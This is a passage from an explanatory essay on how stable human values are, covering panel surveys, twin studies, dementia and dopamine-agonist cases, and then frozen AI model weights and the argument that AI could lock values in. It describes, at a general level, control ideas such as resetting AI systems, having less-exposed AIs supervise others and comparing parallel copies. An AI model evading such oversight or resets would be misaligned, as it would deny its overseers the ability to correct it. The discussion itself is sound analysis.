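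### Rank order, averages and profiles

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla score 2, 3 and 4 for security at age 25, and 3, 4 and 5 at 40. Security has become more important to all of them, but their rank-order stability is perfect, with a correlation of 1 between the two ages. If Ana and Carla had instead swapped scores by 40 and Ben had stayed at 3, the average would not have changed, but the correlation would be −1. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can therefore find both high rank-order stability and a clear change in the average.

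Neither measure shows whether Ana still puts security above freedom. To find out, researchers correlate her scores on all the values at one time with her scores at another. The result, called profile stability, is easy to overestimate because even strangers tend to have similar profiles, with most people ranking benevolence high and power low. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid to late adolescence* (2025) reports an average profile stability of 0.66 over three years, but only 0.45 for the part of a profile that distinguished one adolescent from the others.

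### Following the same people

In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) surveyed 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, at four-year intervals. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Profile stability also rose. It was above 0.45 for three quarters of the participants in the first interval and above 0.61 for three quarters in the second.

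Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and also found that value priorities were highly stable. The exception was conservation among women, which was most stable at around 50 and less stable after that.

The Dutch figures are lower. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, analysed seven surveys of 1,599 people between 2008 and 2020. Rank-order stability averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys and 0.44 over the twelve years. The twelve-year figure was lowest, at 0.34, in the youngest generation, who were about 21 at the start, and highest, at 0.47, among baby boomers. Profile stability averaged 0.61 but ranged from almost −1 to 1. A few people had apparently reversed their priorities, though some of them may have misread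 the scale.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German panels in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. Correlations between people's value scores in consecutive surveys, about three and a half years apart, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. The other was a 26-year national panel, from which they used 7,833 people, although only 22 percent provided data spanning the whole period. Correlations between consecutive surveys, two to nine years apart, ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 and were mostly higher in the later years. Because these correlations compare only consecutive surveys, they do not show how well a person's position relative to others at 21 predicted their position at 45.

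People who stay in a panel may also have more stable values than those who leave. The 1,599 Dutch participants were 24 percent of those who had answered the values questions in 2008, and they were older on average than the original group.

### How much of the change is error

A correlation below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's values changed. People misread questions, answer in a hurry or have a bad day. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from such random error. If r is the observed correlation and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities on the two occasions, the estimated correlation without error is

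r_true = r / √(R₁ × R₂)

If reliability was 0.8 on both occasions, correcting for it raises the correlation of 0.69 from Vecchione and colleagues to about 0.86 (0.69 / 0.8), and their 0.77 to 0.96. These corrected values depend heavily on the assumed reliability. At 0.7, the 0.69 would become 0.99, which would leave almost no room for real change in four years.

The Dutch data allow another estimate of stability that doesn't require assuming a reliability. The average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. If lasting change had caused the whole drop from 1 to 0.53 in the first year, eleven more years should have lowered the correlation much further. Most of that first drop must therefore come from error or short-lived changes. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 removes the first-year drop and gives a rough estimate of 0.83 for stability over the other eleven years. The same reasoning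 was used to separate noise from drift in the mouse cortex.

Confusing error with change can make values look much less stable than they are. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied 10,860 members of the same Dutch panel over 11 years. They attribute about half of the variation in scores to differences within the same person over time, and treat this as value change. But that half also includes the effects of careless answers and passing moods. Differences in people's steady upward or downward trends explained only about 1 to 2 percent of the variation, compared with 3 to 10 percent in the German panels.

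### Which values rise with age

In both German panels, self-transcendence and conservation became more important between early adulthood and the mid-forties, while self-enhancement became less important. Openness to change fell in the national panel, but among the activists it dipped in their thirties and then returned to its earlier level.

Conservation changed most, but the national panel measured it by asking how important it was to have children and a happy relationship. A 21-year-old who later becomes a parent will probably rate children as more important without caring more about order or custom. The activists answered questions about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and their average rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. This is better evidence that conservation itself increased, though the activists are not typical of Germans.

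Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that the Dutch changes were slow. Universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or a fifth of a standard deviation in ten years, and stimulation and achievement fell slightly more slowly. Benevolence and conformity tended to rise in younger adults and fall in older ones. In the United States, Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues surveyed 864 adults up to four times over three years for *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (2019) and found that participants became less materialistic and less focused on their own interests.

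It is much harder to learn about ageing by comparing people of different ages in a single year than by following the same people over time. Young Dutch adults valued pleasure more than older ones did, probably because the older people had valued it less all along. Leijen and colleagues found no decline in any generation over twelve years, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu found a slight rise. The New Zealand results show how easily the two comparisons are confused. Leijen and colleagues cite them as evidence that self-transcendence and conservation increase, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that older people scored higher on both but that individuals' own scores fell over the three years.

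Even a long panel can't fully separate ageing from the effects of a generation or a historical period, because a person's age is always the current year minus their year of birth. Broad value categories can also hide changes. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) compared 80,814 people of different ages who had taken an online quiz, and found that questions meant to measure the same value could show different age patterns. For example, the quiz measured security with one question about being organised and another about stable government.

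### Values compared with personality traits

Psychologists have far more long-term data on personality traits, such as sociability or anxiety, than on values. The recent meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change* used data from 189 samples and 178,503 people for its analysis of rank-order stability alone. It updates earlier syntheses, which found that traits are both stable and changeable throughout life.

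The fairest way to compare the stability of values and personality traits is to measure both in the same people. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) did this with Australian adults over two years in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*. The average correlation over time was 0.75 for traits (2,424 people) and 0.55 for values (2,875 people). But the stability of values differed greatly between low and high levels of importance, which the team estimated separately. For power over money and resources, the estimate was 0.25 near the bottom of the range and 0.92 near the top. At the 80th percentile, values were on average as stable as traits (0.77 against 0.74).

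If this is right, people are most likely to keep the values that matter most to them. Benevolence and security did not follow the pattern, perhaps because social norms push everyone to act on them. The scoring may exaggerate the pattern because its ratio spreads high scores further apart than low ones. But the team found a similar pattern when they compared answers from two types of questionnaire.

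### What keeps values in place

Twin studies suggest that genes have some influence. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that differ between people. If identical twins also have more similar values, genes may explain the difference. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences, is

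h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Schermer, Feather and colleagues (2008), in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, studied 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33. For universalism, the correlation was 0.35 between identical twins and 0.19 between fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 32 percent. Their fuller model gave 33 percent, with a margin of error from 0 to 47 percent. Estimates for the other values ranged from zero for achievement to 38 percent for conformity. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, reports statistically significant estimates from 24.5 to 85.7 percent. That range excludes non-significant results, so it probably overstates the influence of genes.

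Upbringing seems to shape children's values less than one might expect. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. Parents and children had similar values mainly because they shared genes. Most of the variation in values came from influences that family members did not share, which could include friends, teachers and chance events, but this estimate also includes measurement error.

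Heritability explains why people differ at one time, not why they stay the same. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues, 2024) addresses stability more directly, though it measured political attitudes rather than values. It studied 2,471 Danish twins over ten years and found that both genes and environment helped keep attitudes stable, but only the environment explained changes. Genes could help keep attitudes stable without fixing anything in the brain. For example, they might make someone more cautious, and that person might then choose a secure job and cautious friends, who keep reinforcing the same priorities.

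Jobs, marriages and other roles could stabilise values because they make the same demands every day. Values change most in early adulthood, when people leave education, start work and form families, but the brain is also still maturing then. In the German national panel, self-enhancement began to fall in the mid-twenties among people without higher education, but later among graduates. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest this is because graduates reach the main events of adult life later. Biological ageing alone should not produce such a delay, so it may be a sign that roles matter.

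Habits may also help keep values stable. Lake and colleagues, drawing on Bardi and Goodwin's model of value change, suggest that people strengthen a value each time they act on it. They cite earlier evidence that valuing tradition predicted traditional behaviour much better among people who valued it highly (a correlation of 0.63) than among those who did not (0.22). This fits the idea, but a strong value could also cause the behaviour without being strengthened by it.

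People also choose surroundings that suit their values. Social work students, for example, care less about power and achievement than business students do. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study that surveyed English police trainees before training and nine months later. Its results suggested that people tend to further develop the values they already hold. If so, a trade unionist who spends an evening each week with other trade unionists has friends who will notice when their commitment fades and can give feedback on the value itself, which a reward in a maze cannot do.

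Finally, values may support one another. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* reports that children and adolescents whose priorities fitted Schwartz's circle less well changed more later. Conflict between their values might have pushed them to change, but careless answers would also make scores look incoherent and unstable. Vecchione and colleagues found that when young adults changed, their scores on neighbouring and opposing values moved as the circle predicts. Some of that could be arithmetic, because once researchers subtract a person's average, one score can't rise unless another falls.

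### What moves values

Researchers have reported changes in people's values after emigration, university, parenthood, an earthquake, terrorist attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic. The effects are usually small and vary widely. Disease and drugs can also change what people care about, sometimes much faster.

Researchers can't easily show that an event changed people's values if those people chose the event. Someone who decides to emigrate may already have begun to value independence more, and couples who want children may already have begun to value family life more. Disasters and recessions are better tests because few people choose them. In the Dutch panel, people gave universalism lower priority when unemployment was higher, and gave benevolence and achievement higher priority when the economy was growing. But everyone in the country went through the same economic cycle, so other events of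 those years could have contributed.

Social influence can slowly change people's values throughout adult life. Thalmayer and colleagues suggest that families, religions and workplaces generally encourage concern for others and discourage selfishness. This would explain why their American participants became less self-interested, though other explanations are possible. The evidence from the Danish twins is more specific. Their views on social issues changed because of influences that both twins shared, so something in their common surroundings was apparently still affecting them as adults. Lake and colleagues also cite experiments that deliberately changed how much people valued benevolence, one of the values that were not more stable when people considered them more important.

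Some of these influences can also keep values stable. A workplace that rewards ambition will help an ambitious employee stay ambitious and may gradually make an unambitious colleague more ambitious. A person who moves to another country may lose the friends and routines that supported their old priorities and gain new ones that support different priorities.

### Steady scores and changing neurons

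None of these panels recorded brain activity, so steady scores do not show whether the same neurons produced them each time. People's answers might also reflect their image of themselves more than their motives. Someone might still describe themselves as generous after they stop caring much about other people.

Dutch adults' values shifted only slightly over a decade, while neural responses to odours in the mouse piriform cortex changed substantially in eight days. But nobody knows whether the neurons that underlie human values drift.

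The surveys limit how much drift could be changing people's values. Uncorrected random drift should push people in different directions, which would lower rank-order stability without moving the average. The average rise in universalism therefore needs another cause, such as new roles or ageing. In the Dutch panel, rank-order stability fell only from 0.53 to 0.44 between the first year and the twelfth, and that decline includes the effects of parenthood, new jobs and everything else that happened to people. If their answers reflect what they care about, either the neurons behind their values drift very little or something corrects most of the effect.

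## Ageing, dementia and drugs that change what people care about

Ordinary neural turnover leaves most people's values roughly as they were, but some physical changes in the brain alter what people care about. One form of dementia can make a considerate person indifferent to others, and a drug for Parkinson's disease can turn someone who never gambled into a compulsive gambler. Normal ageing also changes the brain a good deal, but its effects on values seem much milder.

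### What normal ageing does to the brain

In 1955, Brody claimed that the human cortex loses neurons with age, and later counts seemed to support this. According to *The times they are a-changin’*, shrunken tissue and samples from diseased brains probably distorted those counts. *Precision Aging* reports that people, monkeys and rodents keep most of their neurons in normal ageing. Reviews still disagree about the hippocampus. *Local synthesis and function of neuro-estrogen and neuro-androgen* finds no change in neuron numbers there or in the prefrontal cortex, while *Age-dependent changes on fractalkine forms and their contribution to neurodegenerative diseases* says regions such as the hippocampus may lose 10 to 60 percent of their neurons.

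Ageing damages the connections between neurons more than the neurons themselves. After 60, people have on average about 20 percent fewer presynaptic terminals, the sending side of synapses, in the frontal cortex. The total length of insulated nerve fibres falls by about 10 percent per decade, and an 80-year-old has about 45 percent less than a 20-year-old. The brain also shrinks by about 0.2 percent a year after 35 and 0.5 percent a year at 60, and the cortex thins most in the frontal lobes. *CNS Ageing in Health and Neurodegenerative Disorders* reports that ageing monkeys lose more thin spines in the prefrontal cortex than in the hippocampus.

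The prefrontal cortex helps people plan and restrain their impulses, so losing synapses there could affect what they pursue. But these reviews link the losses mainly to learning, memory and other thinking skills. Average values shift slightly with age, though new roles could explain that just as well as synapse loss could. In the Dutch panel, rank-order stability was highest among baby boomers, many of whom turned sixty during the survey. This is hard to reconcile with a large effect of early brain ageing. A better test would be to scan people's brains and measure their values repeatedly over the same years.

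### Frontotemporal dementia

In frontotemporal dementia (FTD), the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes waste away. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, about half of patients show sociopathic behaviour, while their memory and sense of direction stay relatively intact. Even in the early stages, they may break rules they used to follow, lose their tact or touch people inappropriately.

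These changes are most typical of the behavioural variant of FTD. Loss of empathy is one of its diagnostic criteria, according to *Affective Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*. *Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* describes early damage in the frontoinsula and the anterior cingulate cortex. These areas are hubs of the salience network, which also includes the amygdala and the ventral striatum and supports emotion, empathy and the sense of one's own body. Patients feel less disgust and embarrassment, but their happiness may be intact or even stronger. Some pursue alcohol and sweets, so a general loss of motivation can't explain how patients have changed.

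Researchers have also given patients moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, finds that patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia choose the sacrifice more readily. They also tend to see accidental harm as intentional and failed attempts at harm as permissible. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, the share of sacrificial answers was related to grey matter volume in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The review links reduced concern for others to shrinkage in several areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, where mice and monkeys have neurons that signal the value of juice.

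Moral dilemmas measure people's judgements about imaginary cases, not how much they care about others. Bad conduct is also ambiguous evidence, because a patient who can no longer restrain an impulse might steal while still thinking it wrong. Loss of empathy is harder to explain as a loss of self-control, so it is the best reason to think that the disease also changes values.

### Asking the relatives

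Patients with dementia are often unaware of their condition, which makes their own reports unreliable. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, therefore surveyed 248 relatives and friends from online support groups. The patients had frontotemporal dementia (FTD; 76), Alzheimer's disease (114) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS; 58). ALS mainly destroys control of movement, so it served as a comparison. About three quarters of the respondents were the patient's partner, and most saw the patient every day.

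The respondents rated how much the patient's traits had changed since the illness began. The main analysis compared 15 moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, with 15 that have little to do with morality, such as creativity, humour and energy. The respondents also answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed the same person. On a scale from 1 to 5 for being the same person "underneath", patients with ALS averaged 4.22, those with Alzheimer's disease 3.37 and those with FTD 2.99. The three illnesses impaired daily life about equally, so their overall severity doesn't explain the difference.

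Across all three groups, moral change predicted the loss of identity best, with a coefficient of 0.73. Respondents who reported one standard deviation more moral change also reported 0.73 standard deviations more change in identity, other symptoms being equal. Language problems had a small effect (0.15), while memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral traits had no measurable effect. This doesn't show that they have no effect at all. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, against 0.52 for moral change. The memory result could be due to chance (p = 0.097), but a sample of 114 is too small to rule out a real effect of that size.

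The main objection is that the survey recorded relatives' judgements rather than measuring the patients' values. A husband may seem like a stranger because his behaviour is hurtful, even if he still cares about the same things. *The moral self and moral duties* adds that it is hard to separate judgements that someone is the same person from judgements that they are merely similar to before. The trait ratings come closer to measuring values, but they rely on memories of what the patient was like before the illness, and symptoms had begun eight years earlier on average. The same respondent supplied both sets of ratings, so someone worn out by caring for the patient might have given lower scores on both. The survey is good evidence that people close to these patients notice moral change and take it seriously, but only indirect evidence that the patients' values changed.

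### Dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward. Many patients take levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine. Others take dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors, or take both. Some people who take agonists begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these impulse control disorders.

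Daniel Weintraub, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. MDedge's *Dopa Therapy May Up Impulse Disorders in PD* reports the results of the study, which the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim funded:

| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
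| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of these | 17% | 7% |

*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found similar overall rates among 470 patients in Luxembourg (15.4 and 6.9 percent). Such surveys miss disorders that have ended or not yet begun. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among patients with no disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5 percent of those who ever took an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4 percent of those who never took one. The 12.4 percent is uncertain (the margin of error runs from 4.8 to 30 percent) because few patients had never taken an agonist, but the gap is still large.

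Parkinson's disease itself is unlikely to cause these problems. In *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013), 18.5 percent of 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients reported impulsive or compulsive symptoms, compared with 20.3 percent of 143 healthy people. These figures are high because the questionnaire also covered other behaviours, such as excessive hobbies. The same problems occur in people who take dopamine agonists for restless legs syndrome. *The Effect of Dopaminergic Medication on Impulse Control and Compulsive Behaviour* (Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies in which healthy laboratory animals developed such behaviours on these drugs.

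Patients often don't mention these problems. Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, describe a Swiss study in which relatives reported excessive sexual behaviour in 55 percent of patients, but only 17 percent of patients reported it themselves. MDedge describes a patient who said she was a churchgoer and did not believe in gambling. When the doctor asked about lottery tickets, she admitted spending $200 a week on them and said she couldn't resist. She may have been sincere both times. The drug could have raised the reward value of a ticket without changing her view of gambling, in which case a values questionnaire would have shown nothing unusual.

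Stopping the agonist usually helps. Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders gradually disappeared after patients stopped taking it. *Behavioural and trait changes in parkinsonian patients with impulse control disorder* reports a trial in which 50 patients switched from an agonist to levodopa for twelve weeks. Their impulsivity scores fell overall, especially in those with compulsive sexual behaviour, although several patients got worse. Everyone knew about the switch, so some of the improvement could have come from expecting to improve.

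Longer studies show that not all patients recover. *Long term follow-up of Parkinson's disease patients with impulse control disorders* (2010) followed 22 patients for an average of 43 months, during which their average agonist dose fell. Sixteen recovered, and the six who didn't had started on higher doses. In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, 53.8 percent of 78 patients still had a disorder after about 4.4 years. But doctors decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19.2 percent of them, so the result mostly doesn't show what happens without the drug.

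When someone does recover, whatever supported their earlier behaviour must have survived the treatment. Their case is like that of the mouse that stops working for water once it has drunk enough, except that their altered state can last for years and cost a family its savings.

### Scattered and systematic change

These cases suggest a distinction between scattered physical changes, which push different neurons or synapses in different directions, and systematic ones, which push a whole system one way or destroy it.

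Suppose the average activity of N neurons signals how good something is. Each neuron changes by a shared amount b, plus a random amount of its own with a standard deviation of s. The average then changes by

b ± s/√N

If s is 10 and b is 1, the shared change in any one neuron is a tenth the size of the random one. But averaged over 10,000 neurons, the random part typically moves the average by only 0.1, while the shared part moves it by 1. Adding more neurons protects a readout against scattered drift for a while, but not against the shared change, b.

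Feedback can correct a shared change only if the change doesn't affect the feedback itself. In the learning rule used for the rats' outcome ports, V ← V + α(R − V), the expected value V settles at the actual reward R. Suppose, for illustration, that an agonist just adds a constant d to the error R − V, though real agonists surely do more. V then settles at R + d. If a lottery ticket loses a dollar on average (R = −1) and d is 2, its value settles at +1, and experience keeps returning it there however often the person loses. Once the drug is gone, d is zero and further experience brings V back to −1, which would fit the gradual recovery of many patients.

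Frontotemporal dementia can also damage people's ability to correct their behaviour. A friend's disapproval usually makes people reconsider how they behave, partly because it embarrasses them. Patients with the behavioural variant feel less embarrassment, so disapproval probably affects them less just as their conduct gets worse. The brain also usually can't replace the neurons that have died.

The distinction is not absolute. Agonists act on the same receptors in everyone who takes them, yet about 83 percent of the patients taking one in Weintraub's study had none of the four disorders at the time. Patients were at higher risk if they were younger, took a higher dose or had a family history of gambling problems, so a systematic change may have little effect unless it is strong or the person is already vulnerable. Normal ageing is also partly systematic, since people lose more frontal synapses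 than they gain, but the remaining synapses may compensate when the loss is slow and widespread.

### Heavy damage elsewhere

Patients with amnesia who could hardly remember events still formed and kept preferences, so destroying a whole system need not change a person's values. ALS can leave someone almost unable to move, yet most respondents in Strohminger and Nichols's survey felt that the patient was still largely the same person. Damage apparently changes values only if it affects a system they depend on.

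There is some independent evidence for such a system. Identifying it only by whether values change when it is damaged could make the argument circular. Frontotemporal dementia and dopamine agonists differ greatly as causes, but brain imaging and animal experiments link the drugs' effects to the striatum and prefrontal cortex, which overlap with the areas the dementia damages. Recordings from healthy animals also show that some neurons in the prefrontal cortex signal reward.

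Early Alzheimer's disease should be a good test, because it often impairs memory long before most other abilities. *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced* found no correlation between patients' memory problems and how far spouses felt the relationship had continued. However, *Changes in personality traits in patients with Alzheimer's Disease* notes that relatives commonly see significant changes in personality. The husband of Auguste D., the first patient Alois Alzheimer described, reported paranoia and aggression. Strohminger and Nichols's Alzheimer's patients also seemed to have changed much more than those with ALS, but many of the Alzheimer's patients had probably been ill too long to count as early cases.

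None of these studies measured the patients' own values. Researchers could give the same values questionnaire every year to people with early Alzheimer's disease and people with the behavioural variant of FTD, and ask a relative of each patient to answer it about the patient. If the distinction is right, ratings of concern for others should fall in most of the FTD patients. In the Alzheimer's patients, the ratings might become more erratic as memory failed, but at first they should show no shared decline.

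## An AI model whose weights are frozen

An AI model can be restored to an earlier version of itself if someone has kept a copy of its weights, but a brain that has lost neurons to dementia cannot.

A frozen model's weights are stored in a file that does not change, so every copy and every new session starts with the same weights. Nothing carries over between sessions unless someone saves it as text. An engineer who suspects that a copy has changed can compare it bit by bit with a reference copy and overwrite any bits that differ.

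Some developers already keep such copies. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It calls this a small, low-cost step, because the main expense is running old models for users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026.

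### Same weights, different answers

A language model with frozen weights can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so the same question should always get the same answer.

Even with frozen weights and no random sampling, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. One person's answer can therefore depend on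 how busy the server is.

tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) gives the company's test results. Thinking Machines sent one request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which began to diverge after about a hundred tokens (words or parts of words). When its engineers made the order of addition the same for any number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

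This variation is noise rather than drift, because each request starts from the same weights. As long as the hardware and software stay the same, two answers given a year apart should differ no more than two given a minute apart.

### Correcting errors by majority vote

Stored numbers can also change by accident, for example when a cosmic ray flips a bit from 0 to 1. Suppose there are three copies of a file, and each bit in each copy has an independent chance p of being wrong. If a computer takes the majority value for each bit, the result is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong:

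P(error) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two copies can be wrong, and the second covers the case where all three are wrong. If p is 1 in 1,000, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 million.

A brain can also correct errors, but probably not this completely. In the earlier calculation of how a readout keeps up with drift, removing a tenth of the error each day left a persistent typical error of 2.3. A bit can only be 0 or 1, so a correct vote restores the original value exactly, with no remaining error to accumulate. The repairs have to be regular, or errors build up in each copy until the vote is no better than chance.

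Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses digital error correction as one step in an argument that values could last for millions of years or longer. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data (about 8 million billion bits) intact for a billion years. One of the authors worked out an answer, assuming that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day and that a computer resets all the copies to the majority value once a day:

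| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | Roughly two million errors in the whole petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Keeping this set of five copies in each of five places would also protect against earthquakes and careless staff, and would take 25 petabytes in total. The calculation assumes that someone supplies electricity and replaces worn-out hardware for a billion years. The reader pointed out that 24 of every 25 petabytes would be spare copies, which might put a civilisation at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. The author replied that a civilisation would need this much protection only for a few crucial files.

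### The argument for lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A government or other institution could then give all its essential work to AI systems that share its goals. Values are locked in, roughly, once it is very unlikely that anyone powerful will adopt different ones.

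The institution would first have to record its values in enough detail to apply them to new situations. Writing is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. A stored AI mind could answer such questions. Error correction would protect that mind in storage. A similar method would protect it while it runs, with several machines performing each step and the most common result going on to the next. Copies around the world would protect it from local disasters.

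These measures don't help if the AI's goals change as it learns on the job, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting AI systems often to a state that the institution has already tested. Some jobs require long experience, which rules out frequent resets. In those jobs, AI systems with less exposure to the work, and so less opportunity to drift, could supervise the ones that do it. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agree.

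Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. People can't consult their own past selves in this way. A seventy-year-old trade unionist can read old letters and ask old friends, but can't ask their twenty-year-old self whether they have stayed true to the cause.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. They are confident that information could be preserved, but less sure that AI systems would keep their goals, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it never met an alien civilisation. Such stability would first require AI with the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably. They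 also warn that frequently resetting human minds would be seriously wrong, and that doing the same to some AI systems might be wrong too.

### Why people's goals change

Finnveden and colleagues list four typical causes of change in human goals, and neural turnover is not among them. The four are ageing, social pressure, new information or arguments, and biological conditions such as starvation.

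The biological evidence supports leaving ordinary turnover out of a comparison between brains and a model with frozen weights. Synapses renew their proteins many times over a life, yet how Dutch adults ranked relative to one another on values was only slightly less stable over twelve years than over one. Turnover can do harm, but brains seem to counteract it well. This evidence is indirect because no study has followed both neurons and values in the same people.

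The support for the four listed causes is uneven:

- **Biological conditions.** Hunger usually changes what someone wants only until they eat. Dopamine agonists and frontotemporal dementia provide stronger evidence that a physical change can alter what people pursue for years. But these cases don't fit the authors' explanation that human goals change partly because this helped our ancestors, since nobody benefits from losing empathy to a disease.
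- **Ageing.** Average values do shift with age, but slowly, and new jobs and children might explain much of the shift.
- **Social pressure.** Among the Danish twins, influences that both twins shared changed their views on social issues. But social surroundings can also hold values in place.
- **New information.** This clearly changes particular preferences, often because the underlying value has stayed the same. It is less clear how often it changes the value itself.

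Storing a model's weights exactly probably does little to make its values more stable than a person's, because brains already seem to cope with synapses wearing out. A machine also doesn't starve or grow old. But it does take in new information, and people and other AI systems can put pressure on it, because it can't act in the world without receiving input from it.

### Changes that error correction can't stop

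Finnveden and colleagues recognise this limit. Error correction makes sure a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes that result from running them correctly. An AI that has to learn about the world might come to value something different without any faulty bits. Most goals also depend on other concepts. If an AI's task is to protect democracy and its understanding of "democracy" changes, its goal may change too.

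A reader in the online discussion asked whether this problem would arise if an AI's goals were separate from the rest of its mind, for example in a formula that scores outcomes. The AI could then learn anything without changing its goals, and lock-in would be the default. The author agreed that storing the file of goals safely would then be enough, and that most of the measures against drift would be unnecessary. But the report mostly assumes that goals are not separate, because human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought.

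The cases of amnesia and frontotemporal dementia suggest that human values are partly separable from memory, but the brain areas involved also do other things, and nobody could copy a person's values out of them. Even storing an AI's values in a separate file might not keep its behaviour stable. If the file contained the goal "reduce suffering", the AI would still need the rest of its mind to recognise suffering, so learning could change how it behaved without changing the file.

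Another reader raised the problem of flawed reasoning. For example, a civilisation might lock in the goal of producing as much happiness as possible, and one of its AI systems might then find an argument for a new way to produce twice as much. If the argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems share a flaw that makes them accept it, they will all start producing something other than happiness.

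A majority vote doesn't help here, because the errors are not independent. Suppose each of three AI systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making its own mistake, and a shared flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misleading all three. The majority is then wrong about 1.03 times in 10,000, almost always because of the shared flaw. Adding a thousand more copies would not bring this below 1 in 10,000. Adding neurons to a readout has the same limitation when a drug pushes them all in the same direction.

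The author suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many different people and AI systems review it, which should make shared mistakes less likely. A civilisation could also forbid its AI systems from doing anything resembling philosophy, but the author thought this a bad idea because it would shield the original values from good arguments as well as bad ones.

### Networks that drift as they learn

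The representations in an artificial network change if it continues to train. A network that learns one task after another usually forgets the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Van der Veldt and colleagues reviewed the methods that prevent this. They concluded that methods that freeze weights or penalise changes to them should suppress drift, while replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for new ones, should allow it.

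Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested this. They trained image-recognition networks on twenty tasks in a row, each with five kinds of image, and after every task they recorded how the network responded to the same images from the first task. They trained ten networks for each method. One of the methods, elastic weight consolidation, makes the network minimise

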